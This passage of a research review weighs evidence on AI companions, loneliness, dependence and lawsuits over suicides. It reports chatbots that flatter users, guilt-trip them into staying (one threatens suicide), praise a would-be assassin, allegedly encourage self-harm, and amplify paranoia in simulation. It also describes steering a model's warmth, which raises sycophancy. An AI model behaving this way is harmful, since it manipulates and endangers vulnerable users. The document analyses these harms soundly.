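None of these trials lasted much longer than a month. The evidence for longer periods comes from surveys and online posts, without random assignment. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for a year. They surveyed people four times, four months apart, and 979 completed every survey, according to Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026). Between 26% and 30% had used a chatbot socially in any given period, which could mean asking it for advice about a life decision.

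Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who felt more isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more by the next, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. On a broader measure of how connected people felt in general, less connected people also tended to use chatbots more later, but greater use did not predict a later loss of connection.

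Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that a general sense of connection is part of a person's stable self-image, which a chatbot is unlikely to alter much in a few months, while feelings of isolation change more easily. This may be right, but testing two measures also makes a chance result more likely. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution. Folk told 404 Media that he would not call the pattern a "spiral", because other changes in people's lives could make them both lonelier and more inclined to use chatbots.

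The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is stronger than the evidence for the other half of the result, since it appeared with both measures. This tendency would make companion users lonelier than other people in any one-off survey, even if chatbots had no effect on loneliness. It may explain why young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness in Gallup's survey of 16 countries.

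The same problem affects *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a much-cited study of Character.AI that appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. It surveyed 1,131 American adults who used the app. Those who said they used it mainly for companionship scored about half a standard deviation lower on well-being, a measure that included loneliness, life satisfaction and social support. The gap was wider among those who used it intensively or confided in it most. Yet across all users, more intensive use went with higher well-being.

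People with fewer friends and relatives to turn to were slightly more likely to use Character.AI mainly for company. If companions made up for a lack of friends, a small social network should have mattered less to the well-being of people who used them this way. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that it mattered either less or more. The headline from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), therefore goes further than a single survey can support.

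*AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, a news item from the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology, describes an Aalto University study of Reddit posts by nearly 2,000 Replika users, covering the year before and the year after each user first mentioned the app. Compared with similar Reddit users, the Replika users came to write more about relationships, but their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

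The comparison group makes this stronger evidence than a one-off survey. But many of the 18 companion users the Aalto team interviewed had turned to AI while lonely or grieving, or after a breakup, and such people might well have written sadder posts over the following year even without Replika. The researchers could match users to people with similar past posts, but not to people who were about to go through a similar breakup.

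### How large the displacement effect might be

The displacement hypothesis predicts that users will be lonelier because they will see less of other people. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Living with AI Companions* by surveying Character.AI users again after about a year. Of the 1,182 people who answered the first survey, 439 answered the second, which also included a question about how much time they spent with others in person.

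The calculation has two steps. Someone who used the chatbot one standard deviation more intensively than average spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people. Someone who spent one standard deviation more time with people scored about 0.14 standard deviations higher on well-being. To get the link that runs from the chatbot through human contact to well-being, one multiplies the two numbers:

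−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

Through this route, a person who uses the chatbot one standard deviation more intensively would have well-being 0.02 standard deviations lower. In a line of 100 people ordered by well-being, that would move someone in the middle by about one place. The links for companionship use and for confiding in the chatbot were about the same size.

Zhang and colleagues' estimates do not support their conclusion that lower in-person contact mainly explains why more engaged users had lower well-being. After they adjusted for contact, a link of −0.06 between intensity and well-being remained, more than twice as large as the link through contact. The remaining link was not statistically significant, so chance could have produced it, but if both estimates are taken at face value, contact accounts for little more than a quarter of the total.

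Even the small link may not be an effect of chatbots. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, alongside chatbot use and well-being at that point. They took account of people's earlier well-being, but could not tell whether or when anyone's social life had shrunk. Suppose a man becomes depressed in the spring, stops seeing his friends, and by the summer is talking to Character.AI every night. He would contribute to the same pattern, even though the depression came first and the chatbot had not taken the place of his friends.

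Dropout adds further uncertainty. Only 37% of the original group returned, largely because most participants had left Prolific, the website where the researchers recruited them. Those who returned tended to have been less happy at the start and to have used the chatbot less intensively than those who didn't. The app would look more harmful than it is if thriving heavy users were especially likely to drop out, and less harmful if struggling ones were. Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction for differences in people's chances of returning, but they acknowledge that it cannot remove bias from things they did not observe. The link is only 0.02, so even a slight bias could erase, double or reverse it.

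### What happened when people gave up AI

A trial that took chatbots away provides better evidence for displacement, though few participants used them mainly for company. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for two weeks or, in the control group, for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI web addresses and recorded whether participants sent ChatGPT messages from any device.

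Compared with the control group, people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the ban ended, they were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. Their mood and broader well-being did not change significantly.

Relationships and personal reflection made up only about 3% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected, so for most participants ChatGPT was not a substitute for a friend, though it may have replaced some small reasons to talk to one. Some participants said that during the ban they had asked relatives for recipes or worked out ideas with colleagues instead of asking ChatGPT. In written answers at the end, about 19% described seeking more contact with others, and 8% mentioned turning to people for things they would have got from AI. Loneliness fell more among people who had held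 a ChatGPT account for longer, but the fall did not depend on how many minutes a day they used it.

Several features of the trial could have affected the result. Participants knew they were giving up AI, and may have expected to become more sociable or made an effort to. Some said they had simply spent less time on their devices. The two-week group could earn an $80 bonus, compared with less than $6 for the control group, and fewer of its members dropped out. The researchers also admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded many of those most attached to it. Even so, this is the only one of these studies to produce evidence of displacement through random assignment, and its participants already used chatbots in their daily lives.

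A randomized experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science also found some evidence for stimulation. People thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have, then either prepared for it with AI or talked to AI about something irrelevant. Those who prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Displacement and stimulation can therefore both be real, even for the same person. A man might rehearse an apology to his sister with a chatbot, make the apology, and later ask the chatbot for advice he would once have asked her for.

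Other things besides chatbots could also be reducing human contact. The same article reports an analysis of recordings from more than 2,000 people, which found that the number of words people spoke per day fell by an average of 338 each year between 2005 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. If a study finds that chatbot users talk less to other people, researchers have to separate the chatbot's effect from a decline that was already under way.

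### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from how long they lasted. A conversation with a chatbot makes people feel less lonely within minutes. After two or three weeks of daily conversations, trials found no lasting benefit. Over a year, greater use is associated with slightly more isolation or lower well-being. Unlike the shorter studies, the longer ones did not use random assignment, so they cannot show that the chatbot was responsible. The later decline may reflect who uses companions heavily, and the findings together do not establish that early relief gradually turns into harm.

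The results depend just as much on what researchers compared the chatbot with. De Freitas and colleagues found it better than 15 minutes alone with one's thoughts. Li found it no better than a journal at reducing loneliness, and worse than a classmate. These results are compatible, and they support Bloom's point that one has to ask what the alternative is. Dunn, who supervised Li's trial, makes a similar point by comparing chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if one is starving and has nothing else, but should not replace better food.

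The type of user may explain more than either, but it has the least evidence behind it. First-year students have hundreds of potential friends nearby, so a chatbot has to compete with good alternatives. Dunn told UBC that companions might be valuable for more isolated people, such as the elderly. None of these trials focused on that group, and most participants had not sought out a companion themselves. An average effect near zero could mean that almost nobody is affected, or that some people benefit while a similar number end up worse off.

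Finally, a companion can meet one need and leave another unmet. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those who had an intimate bond with it. People with closer bonds were much more likely to feel connected and cared for, but loneliness differed only a little between the groups. A user may therefore be right that her companion makes her feel cared for, and still be about as lonely as someone who treats AI as a tool.

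Short-term relief from loneliness is well established, but there is little sign that it leads to a lasting reduction, at least among the kinds of people who have taken part in trials. The evidence of lasting harm is also weak, and the estimated effects on the average user are small. It is plausible that companions displace time with other people, and this has some experimental support, but mostly from people who gave up an assistant they used for work and information.

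### A trial that would settle the question

A decisive trial would recruit people who were about to start using a companion anyway, since theirs is the outcome in dispute. Researchers would randomly assign them to start straight away, wait a year, or receive regular messages from a human volunteer. The waiting group would show what happens without a companion, and the volunteer group would show whether a chatbot is a reasonable substitute when human company is available. Because people in the waiting group could download a different app, the researchers would need to pay them to wait and check that they did, as Zhao and colleagues did with their browser extension.

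The researchers would ask about loneliness at random times of day, so that they did not measure only the relief after a conversation. They would record time spent with other people every month from the beginning. If the companion displaces human contact, the companion group should first spend less time with other people and then become lonelier. The researchers would also need to keep following people who abandoned the app and count them in the group they were randomly assigned to. Otherwise the results would describe only the users who liked the app.

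The trial would need roughly 1,600 people in each group at the end for a simple comparison to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, about the size that Zhao and colleagues found. Measuring loneliness at the start would reduce that number, but the trial would have to recruit extra people to allow for dropout. Detecting an effect of 0.02 would take about 39,000 people in each group, which is hardly worth the money for so small an average effect.

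It would be more useful to run the trial separately in groups that may respond in opposite ways, especially older people with few visitors and young adults with many possible friends. If the older people with a companion became less lonely than those on the waiting list, that would vindicate Bloom's case for companions in that group, regardless of the results for young adults. Teenagers need a different design, because few ethics committees would let researchers assign a 14-year-old to an AI companion for a year. Researchers could instead recruit teenagers who already use one and randomly assign some to a time limit or a break of several weeks, with support for anyone who found it distressing.

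## Whether attachment becomes dependence

Some of those teenagers would hardly notice a break from their companion. Others would be miserable, but that would not prove they were emotionally dependent on it, since people are also miserable when a good friend moves away. The best evidence on whether ordinary people move from attachment towards dependence comes from the British trial by Kirk and colleagues. Over four weeks, a warmer chatbot made people want more AI company without improving their emotional or social health. That could be a first step towards dependence, but there is much less evidence on how many people go further.

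### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

To vary the chatbot's warmth in measured steps, the researchers used a steering vector, which directly changes the model's internal calculations. Written instructions work poorly for this because a user can undo them by asking the chatbot to talk like a close friend.

As a language model processes a message, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations shifts them in a particular direction, and some directions correspond to recognisable traits in what the model writes. To find the direction for relationship-seeking, Kirk and colleagues took Llama-3.1-70B, a model that Meta released in 2024, and some 16,000 examples that each paired a warm reply with a cold one. They searched for a list of numbers, v, with two properties: adding it at one of the middle layers made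 the warm replies more likely, and subtracting it made the cold ones more likely. If h stands for the original activations, the steered model works with

h + λv

The number λ sets the strength. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. At +1 its replies are at their most relationship-seeking, and at −1 they are formal and distant. In a simulated test, requests for a different style moved a strongly steered model by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models that relied on written instructions.

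However, steering also raised the model's score on sycophancy tests, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. The trial therefore cannot separate the effect of friendliness from that of flattery and agreement, though the products people use probably combine them too.

The researchers randomly assigned each of the 2,028 UK adults one of five strengths (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1), either emotional topics or debates about UK policy, and a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday, then rated how engaging and likeable it was from 0 to 100. On Fridays they also rated their attachment, including how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again roughly a month later.

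### Less pleasure, more attachment

In the first session, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. About half of the change came from people finding the warm models less engaging, and the other half from people finding the cold ones more engaging. Participants never rated the warm models as significantly more helpful. Companies that train chatbots on people's preferences usually rely on ratings of brief exchanges, which measure a warm model's appeal when it is strongest.

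Attachment, by contrast, grew. People with a warm model reported about 6 points more sadness when the week's conversations ended. This sadness increased by about 2 points a week across all groups, and somewhat faster with the warm models. Most of the increase came in the last week, so it may partly reflect participants' impending loss of access. At the end of the month, people who had used a warm model were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI company in future. A single session with a warm model had no such effect a month later.

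Since people may not describe their own feelings accurately, the researchers also tested behaviour. They told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the AI and finishing at once. Although saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, 44% did it. Some were no doubt being polite, but the odds of a goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session. Goodbyes are still a doubtful measure of affection, because people with warm models were no more likely overall to say goodbye than people with cold models. At the coldest setting, 16% of those who said goodbye felt more negative about the AI afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings.

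Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI company all peaked at moderate warmth, around λ = 0.5, and the warmest setting put some people off. Kirk and colleagues' comparison of 100 models helps place commercial products on this scale. The median model from 2025 behaved like the steered model at λ = 0.28, slightly closer to the peak than to neutral.

The topic of conversation also mattered. People assigned emotional topics came to rely on the AI about 9 points more and were 7.5 points more inclined to seek AI company in future, although participants rated these conversations less helpful than political ones. Memory made little difference to attachment. Participants noticed when the chatbot had a memory, but even when it didn't, they rated the warm models 13 points higher for seeming to remember them.

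People who talked to a warm model ended up about as healthy as those who talked to a cold one. The two groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations on a combined measure of emotional health and 0.04 on one of social health, and the margins of error rule out a difference of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation. A warm model improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the weeks. Participants who discussed emotional matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, but no worse than people who had talked to the AI only once, so the emotional conversations may have been unhelpful rather than harmful.

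### Wanting without liking

Addiction researchers distinguish between liking something, the pleasure it gives, and wanting it, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but in an addiction they can separate, so that a gambler feels driven back to a slot machine he no longer enjoys.

Kirk and colleagues looked for this separation in each participant. They measured liking by how engaging and likeable the person found the AI, and wanting by the sadness at the end of each week. Both rose over the month in 45% of people and both fell in 18%. Another 14% came to like the AI more but want it less. The remaining 23% came to want it more but like it less, which the researchers describe as a signal of "dependency formation".

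This last pattern was more common with the warm models, with an odds ratio of 1.28. To see what that means in people, one needs a base rate, and the trial's figures imply that about 21% of those with a cold model showed the pattern. The odds are the share who show it divided by the share who do not:

- with a cold model, 0.21 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 0.266
- with a warm model, 0.266 × 1.28 ≈ 0.340

As a share, the second figure is 0.340 ÷ 1.340, or about 25.4%. The warm models therefore added about 4.4 percentage points, so for roughly every 23 people (1 ÷ 0.044) who use a warm model instead of a cold one, one more should show the pattern. Epidemiologists call this figure the "number needed to harm". It fell to 11 when Kirk and colleagues compared people who had emotional conversations with a warm model to people who had political conversations with a cold one. The first group's experience is closer to what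 a companion app offers.

"Harm" is a strong word for what the trial measured. The classification depended only on whether each trend went up or down, so a slight change could count. The warm models' ratings also started higher, so they had more room to fall. After twenty sessions the warm models were still more engaging on average, so a person in the "dependency" group could like his chatbot better than someone in the cold group whose liking had risen. The evidence for the figure of 23 is borderline, because its p-value of 0.025 comes from a test that looked only for an increase. A test for change in either direction would give about 0.05. The statistical evidence for the figure of 11 is stronger.

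There is also a more innocent explanation, since the excitement wears off in a good marriage too, while the attachment deepens. Kirk and colleagues reply that the comparison fails because participants felt less understood by the AI as the weeks passed, especially with the warm models. This is a fair answer, but the study was not much like a marriage, or like an evening with Replika. Participants earned £12 an hour for four weeks of short conversations on topics from a menu, with an open model that companies' own models had already surpassed. The researchers also did not use a clinical measure of dependence, which would have asked about things like lost sleep, neglected work and failed attempts to stop.

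### When a companion changes or disappears

A harsher test of dependence comes when a company changes a companion that users chose for themselves. After Italy's order against Replika on 3 February 2023, its developer, Luka, removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions abruptly stopped flirting and answered "let's change the subject". Users wrote of heartbreak and sexual rejection, and the moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Luka restored the feature for existing users on 24 March.

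De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, compared users' posts before and after the change and found more signs of mourning and poor mental health afterwards. Distressed users are more likely to post, so the comparison probably overstates the effect on users as a whole. The researchers attribute the reaction to users feeling that the companion was no longer the same individual. People judge whether someone is still the same person largely by character, so a partner who turns cold overnight can seem like a stranger, even if the name and memories remain.

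Their surveys also suggest that users felt more than a customer's annoyance. Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, though less than a pet, but did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed. In another survey, 101 people from Replika forums felt closer to their companion than to a close friend. The respondents were volunteers from communities of enthusiasts, and people often predict their own grief badly.

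The Soulmate app closed in the autumn of 2023. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that some users held digital funerals. It cites a study by Jaime Banks, who found that people wavered between seeing the closure as the end of a product, a break-up and a death.

People can also grieve for a general-purpose assistant. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025, brought it back for paying users within days after protests, and withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026. Borges and Gill (2026), in *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, describe how thousands of users mourned it under the slogan #Keep4o, for its personality rather than what it could do. De Freitas and colleagues found a stronger reaction to the Replika change than to the arrival of GPT-5, with more sadness in users' posts and more talk of having lost the companion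 completely. Users of either product who had described the chatbot as a partner or something similar were the most likely to express poor mental health.

One could object that this grief is evidence of a bond, not an illness. People grieve for a dog or a friend who has died, and nobody concludes that they were unwell beforehand. Similarly, the Replika users' distress shows that they were attached and that Luka could hurt them by changing its software overnight. We can't infer from it whether they had needed the companion to cope or had neglected other things for it.

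Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a Reddit post that shows how someone can be attached to a companion without being dependent on it. A married man had been role-playing as a prince with a female knight who protected him. He noticed he was spending more and more time in that world, so he uninstalled the app, and then felt empty and "broken". His growing use looks like the beginning of dependence, but he was able to stop, and his grief came afterwards. Across the five forums the team studied, people who ended the relationship themselves tended to find more closure, while those who believed a change was reversible could get stuck trying to repair the companion. Some of the distress may therefore come from the way companies end these relationships, and a clear farewell might reduce it.

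### The urge to look after a chatbot

Attachment theory mostly explains why people go to someone for comfort. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) argues that companions also exploit the opposite urge, to comfort someone who seems to be in distress. Leaving such a companion is hard because the person both gives up a source of comfort and feels that she is abandoning someone who needs her.

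De Freitas calls AI companions "hyper attachment" objects because they combine features that other targets of attachment only partly have. A celebrity does not reply, a pet cannot discuss a bad day, and a friend is sometimes busy or critical. Pets and people need looking after, but their needs have limits. A dog stops begging for a while after it eats, whereas a companion can ask for reassurance indefinitely.

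Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, found many such appeals when they interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI between the ages of 18 and 25. One woman said her companion asked her every morning whether she really loved him and would not believe her, though she "kept swearing" that she did. A student told his companion that he was tired of studying, and it replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. The student immediately asked what was worrying it. The woman suspected that some of her companion's messages were the platform's way of getting her to chat, but she thought he might need company more than she did.

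Not every appeal of this kind is a company's deliberate choice. Another participant's companion, a character that a user had written based on a mentally ill figure from a book, threatened to kill himself if she left. She still ended the relationship, and five other participants ended theirs. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) hypothesizes that companions may cause harm by arousing protectiveness, by seeming anxious about being abandoned, and by offering relationships that have no natural end. It leaves these hypotheses for others to test.

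The steering trial gives the theory some indirect support. People who used a warm model rated AI 11 points higher on how conscious it seemed, and moved 14 points along a scale from "tool" to "friend". Someone who half believes that a chatbot has feelings has more reason to worry about hurting it. But the researchers did not ask whether participants felt responsible for the AI.

The theory seems to conflict with Ruo-Ning Li's suggestion that chatbots relieve loneliness less than classmates do because users can't give anything back, but both could be right. Li's chatbot was meant to support students and presumably seldom asked for support itself, whereas many companions do. If Li is right about the value of giving, a companion that asks for care might be more satisfying and therefore harder to leave.

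De Freitas makes two testable predictions. First, appeals to a user's sympathy, such as the pleas some apps send when people say goodbye, should keep users chatting longer if they are already attached. Second, feelings of guilt and responsibility should help explain why some users withdraw from other people, even after researchers account for how much comfort those users get from the chatbot. He suggests that older people who have lost a spouse or a pet may be especially susceptible, because they have fewer others to look after.

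### Accounts of addiction

Some users say they are addicted. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries about compulsive use. They attribute it to the "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which people can get exactly what they want with almost no effort. They distinguish three types of addiction: losing oneself in role-play, relying on a companion for social contact, and being unable to stop asking questions. People with the third type can use a chatbot compulsively without being attached to it.

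The posts describe recognised components of behavioural addiction, including conflict with the rest of life and relapse after an attempt to quit. Other components are constant preoccupation, needing more of the activity to get the same effect, and feeling bad without it. In a mild example of relapse, one of Chen and Hiniker's participants tried to leave the app Kindroid but went back because its moving avatars seemed so lifelike.

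Shen and colleagues found these accounts by searching for words such as "addiction" and "hooked", so the accounts don't show how common the problem is. They acknowledge that critics doubt that chatbot addiction is a distinct condition, because there is little evidence that it impairs people's lives. The World Health Organization's definition of gaming disorder suggests a reasonable standard. It requires that a person has lost control over gaming, puts it ahead of other interests and continues despite the damage, typically for a year. Some of the Reddit users may well meet an equivalent standard for chatbots, but their posts alone are not enough to diagnose them.

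New questionnaires could help if they measure attachment and dependence separately. The scale in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) lists "I am deeply emotionally dependent on interacting with the AI" under emotional dependence. But it also lists "I regard this AI as my emotional companion" there. A contented user who could easily stop might agree with that statement, so a high score could reflect either attachment or dependence.

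Some users who were already struggling show signs of an unhealthy cycle. According to *Beyond Her* (2026), mildly distressed people who used role-play companions felt better that day, but their mood then got worse. This pattern could drive someone back to the app for relief, but it could also arise because people turn to the app at a low point in a bad week that would have continued anyway. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt "really sad that I'm venting to an AI" because there seemed to be nobody else. The chatbot supported this person but also reminded them of being alone.

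Most people who use chatbots can apparently do without them. When Zhao and colleagues paid ChatGPT users to give up AI for two weeks, 81% of those who completed the final survey had complied fully, and their mood did not get significantly worse. Two weeks after the ban, they reported using AI less than the control group did, and felt more competent and more in control of their lives. Few of them used it mainly for company, so they are a poor guide to how someone in love with a companion would cope. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 439 users of the companion app Character.AI again after about a year, and 108 of them, a quarter, no longer used chatbots at all, though nobody knows how hard they found it to stop.

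### How to catch dependence as it develops

Evidence is missing for the period between the first month, which the steering trial covered, and the point at which someone posts on a forum about addiction. Researchers could recruit people as they begin to use a companion and follow them for at least a year, recording with their permission how long they use it. Every few weeks, they would ask participants how much they enjoyed it, whether they had tried to cut down, and whether they had lost sleep or neglected work or friends. Dependence would mean that people used the companion as much as before, or more, while enjoying it less and suffering more harm. If use and enjoyment fell together, people would be losing interest.

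The researchers could then randomly assign some participants to a two-week break and compare them with people who gave up something else they enjoyed, such as a video game or a group chat. Sadness in the first few days would be unsurprising. It would be more worrying if people could not keep to a break they had agreed to, or still could not function normally by the end.

To test De Freitas's theory, researchers could randomly give some users a companion that is just as warm but never claims to need them. If he is right, those users should feel less guilty about leaving and find it easier to leave. However, people may carry their habits from one chatbot to another. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 companion users talk to a plain chatbot once a week, and by the third week they were coming to see it more as they saw their own companions. The test would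 therefore need participants who had never had an AI companion before.

Such a study could also show who is at risk. Earlier surveys cited by Shen and colleagues link problematic use to low self-esteem and anxiety about being abandoned, but most people with those traits may never develop a problem. If measurements from the first week identified most of the people who were struggling a year later, an app could offer limits early to users at risk and leave everyone else alone.

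## Deaths, delusions and the risk to children

Some people have died by suicide or lost touch with reality after weeks or months of intense conversation with a chatbot. Most public information about these cases comes from lawsuits, in which each side picks the passages that help it from a very long transcript. None of the suits described below has ended in a verdict. They give good reason to think that chatbots have responded very badly to some people in danger, but we can't infer from them how often this happens or how many of these people would have come to harm anyway.

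### The suits against Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, alleging that the chatbot had drawn him into an exploitative emotional and sexual relationship, reinforced his suicidal thoughts and contributed to his death. The conversations are well documented, but whether they contributed to his death has not been established.

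Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the US constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept this at that early stage and let most of the case go ahead. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others. The terms are confidential, according to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*. The judge then dismissed the case, so no court will decide what the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death.

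Kentucky sued Character.AI on 8 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the case as the first of its kind by a state. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) alleges in the complaint that the company called children's safety a "top priority" while its characters had sexual conversations with children and trivialised self-harm and drug use. The complaint also alleges that some characters called themselves therapists or doctors. The state has not yet proved these allegations.

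Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, blaming high costs, lawsuits and regulators. Bankruptcy generally pauses private suits against a company but doesn't stop states from enforcing their laws. The company also put users' conversations up for sale. Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) counts more than 21 million American accounts, with over 2.1 million registered to minors. Oregon and other states objected that a buyer would not have to delete a user's data on request.

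The company replied in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the winning bidder will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, will pay over $32 million and keep the platform running. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, identifies its backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December 2026.

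### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it. He died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened.

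OpenAI responded in November 2025 that Adam had been having suicidal thoughts since long before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken OpenAI's rules by getting around its safeguards. Even if these claims are true, much of what his parents allege could also be true. A chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and go along with a suicide plan in the next, so the number of referrals doesn't show whether the conversation as a whole made him safer.

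In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) combined the Raine case with eleven others and paused them all until a single judge could take charge. OpenAI had supported the move, but Adam's father and one other plaintiff opposed it. By August the new judge had approved the plaintiffs' choice of lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). A trial is therefore probably some way off.

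In their petition to combine the cases, the plaintiffs' lawyers blamed ChatGPT's design. They listed its memory for intimate details, its humanlike manner, its flattery and its availability at any hour, which they said could replace human relationships. Several of these features are the ones that contented users of companions value most. If the lawyers are right, it will be difficult to remove the danger without losing some of what users find comforting.

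One of the combined cases concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. His mother's estate sued in the state court, and his own estate brought a separate federal suit claiming that ChatGPT drove him to it. In April 2026 a federal judge let that suit proceed, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025). The judge ruled on whether two courts could hear related cases, not on whether ChatGPT was to blame.

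The state of Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling people, especially parents, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. The states allege that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

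These suits are at an early stage, in nine state courts. To win on the main charge, the states would presumably have to show that OpenAI misled the public, which is easier than proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. The states could therefore win without establishing how dangerous ChatGPT is.

### How a conversation can feed a delusion

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds with complete conviction whatever the evidence. Journalists often call delusions linked to chatbots "AI psychosis", though this is not a diagnosis. One of the best documented cases came before ChatGPT. On Christmas Day 2021, 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. A criminal court heard that he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a Replika companion. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed.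 He had wanted to attack the royal family before he downloaded the app, but the chatbot encouraged him.

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, propose a mechanism for such cases, which they call bidirectional belief amplification. For example, a woman who suspects that her colleagues are plotting against her might tell a chatbot, which tends to agree with its users because of preference training. She may take its agreement as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and state her suspicion more firmly. The model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so her firmer statement raises the chance of a more suspicious reply. If the app saves notes about her, the plot may come up again the next day as an established fact.

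A friend might interrupt this process by getting bored or telling her she is wrong. But if she comes to trust the chatbot more than her friends, she will see less of the people who could correct her. Dohnány and colleagues expect the risk to be greatest for people with psychosis, who tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, and for socially anxious people, who may prefer a listener that cannot reject them. Two of the researchers have seen similar patterns in patients at British mental health clinics.

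To test the idea, the team had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini play both the user and the chatbot in 300 conversations of ten turns. The user began each one by complaining that colleagues had not invited them to lunch. The simulated users varied in how paranoid they were, and the chatbot had one of six personas, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. Another copy of the model then rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10.

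A more paranoid message from the user or the chatbot predicted a more paranoid reply from the other, even after the researchers accounted for how paranoid the replying side had already been. The coefficient was 0.45 for the user's influence on the chatbot and 0.37 for the chatbot's influence on the user; zero would mean no link.

The first result is more informative because the simulation used a real chatbot. It suggests that this model picks up a user's paranoia when it should be steadying them. The second shows only how a language model imitates a frightened person. A real person might become suspicious of the chatbot or close the app. The researchers also gave the chatbot its personas at the start, assuming that long conversations could produce them, so the simulation does not show that an ordinary chatbot would drift that far. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users reveal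 little about human thinking and that nobody knows how common the process is.

Some plaintiffs describe something very similar. A Californian with bipolar disorder claims that ChatGPT deepened his delusions when he shared them and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. But mania can make a person talk for hours and feel certain of things even without a chatbot, so a transcript of a worsening illness may look much the same whether or not the chatbot is the cause.

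### How chatbots respond to people in crisis

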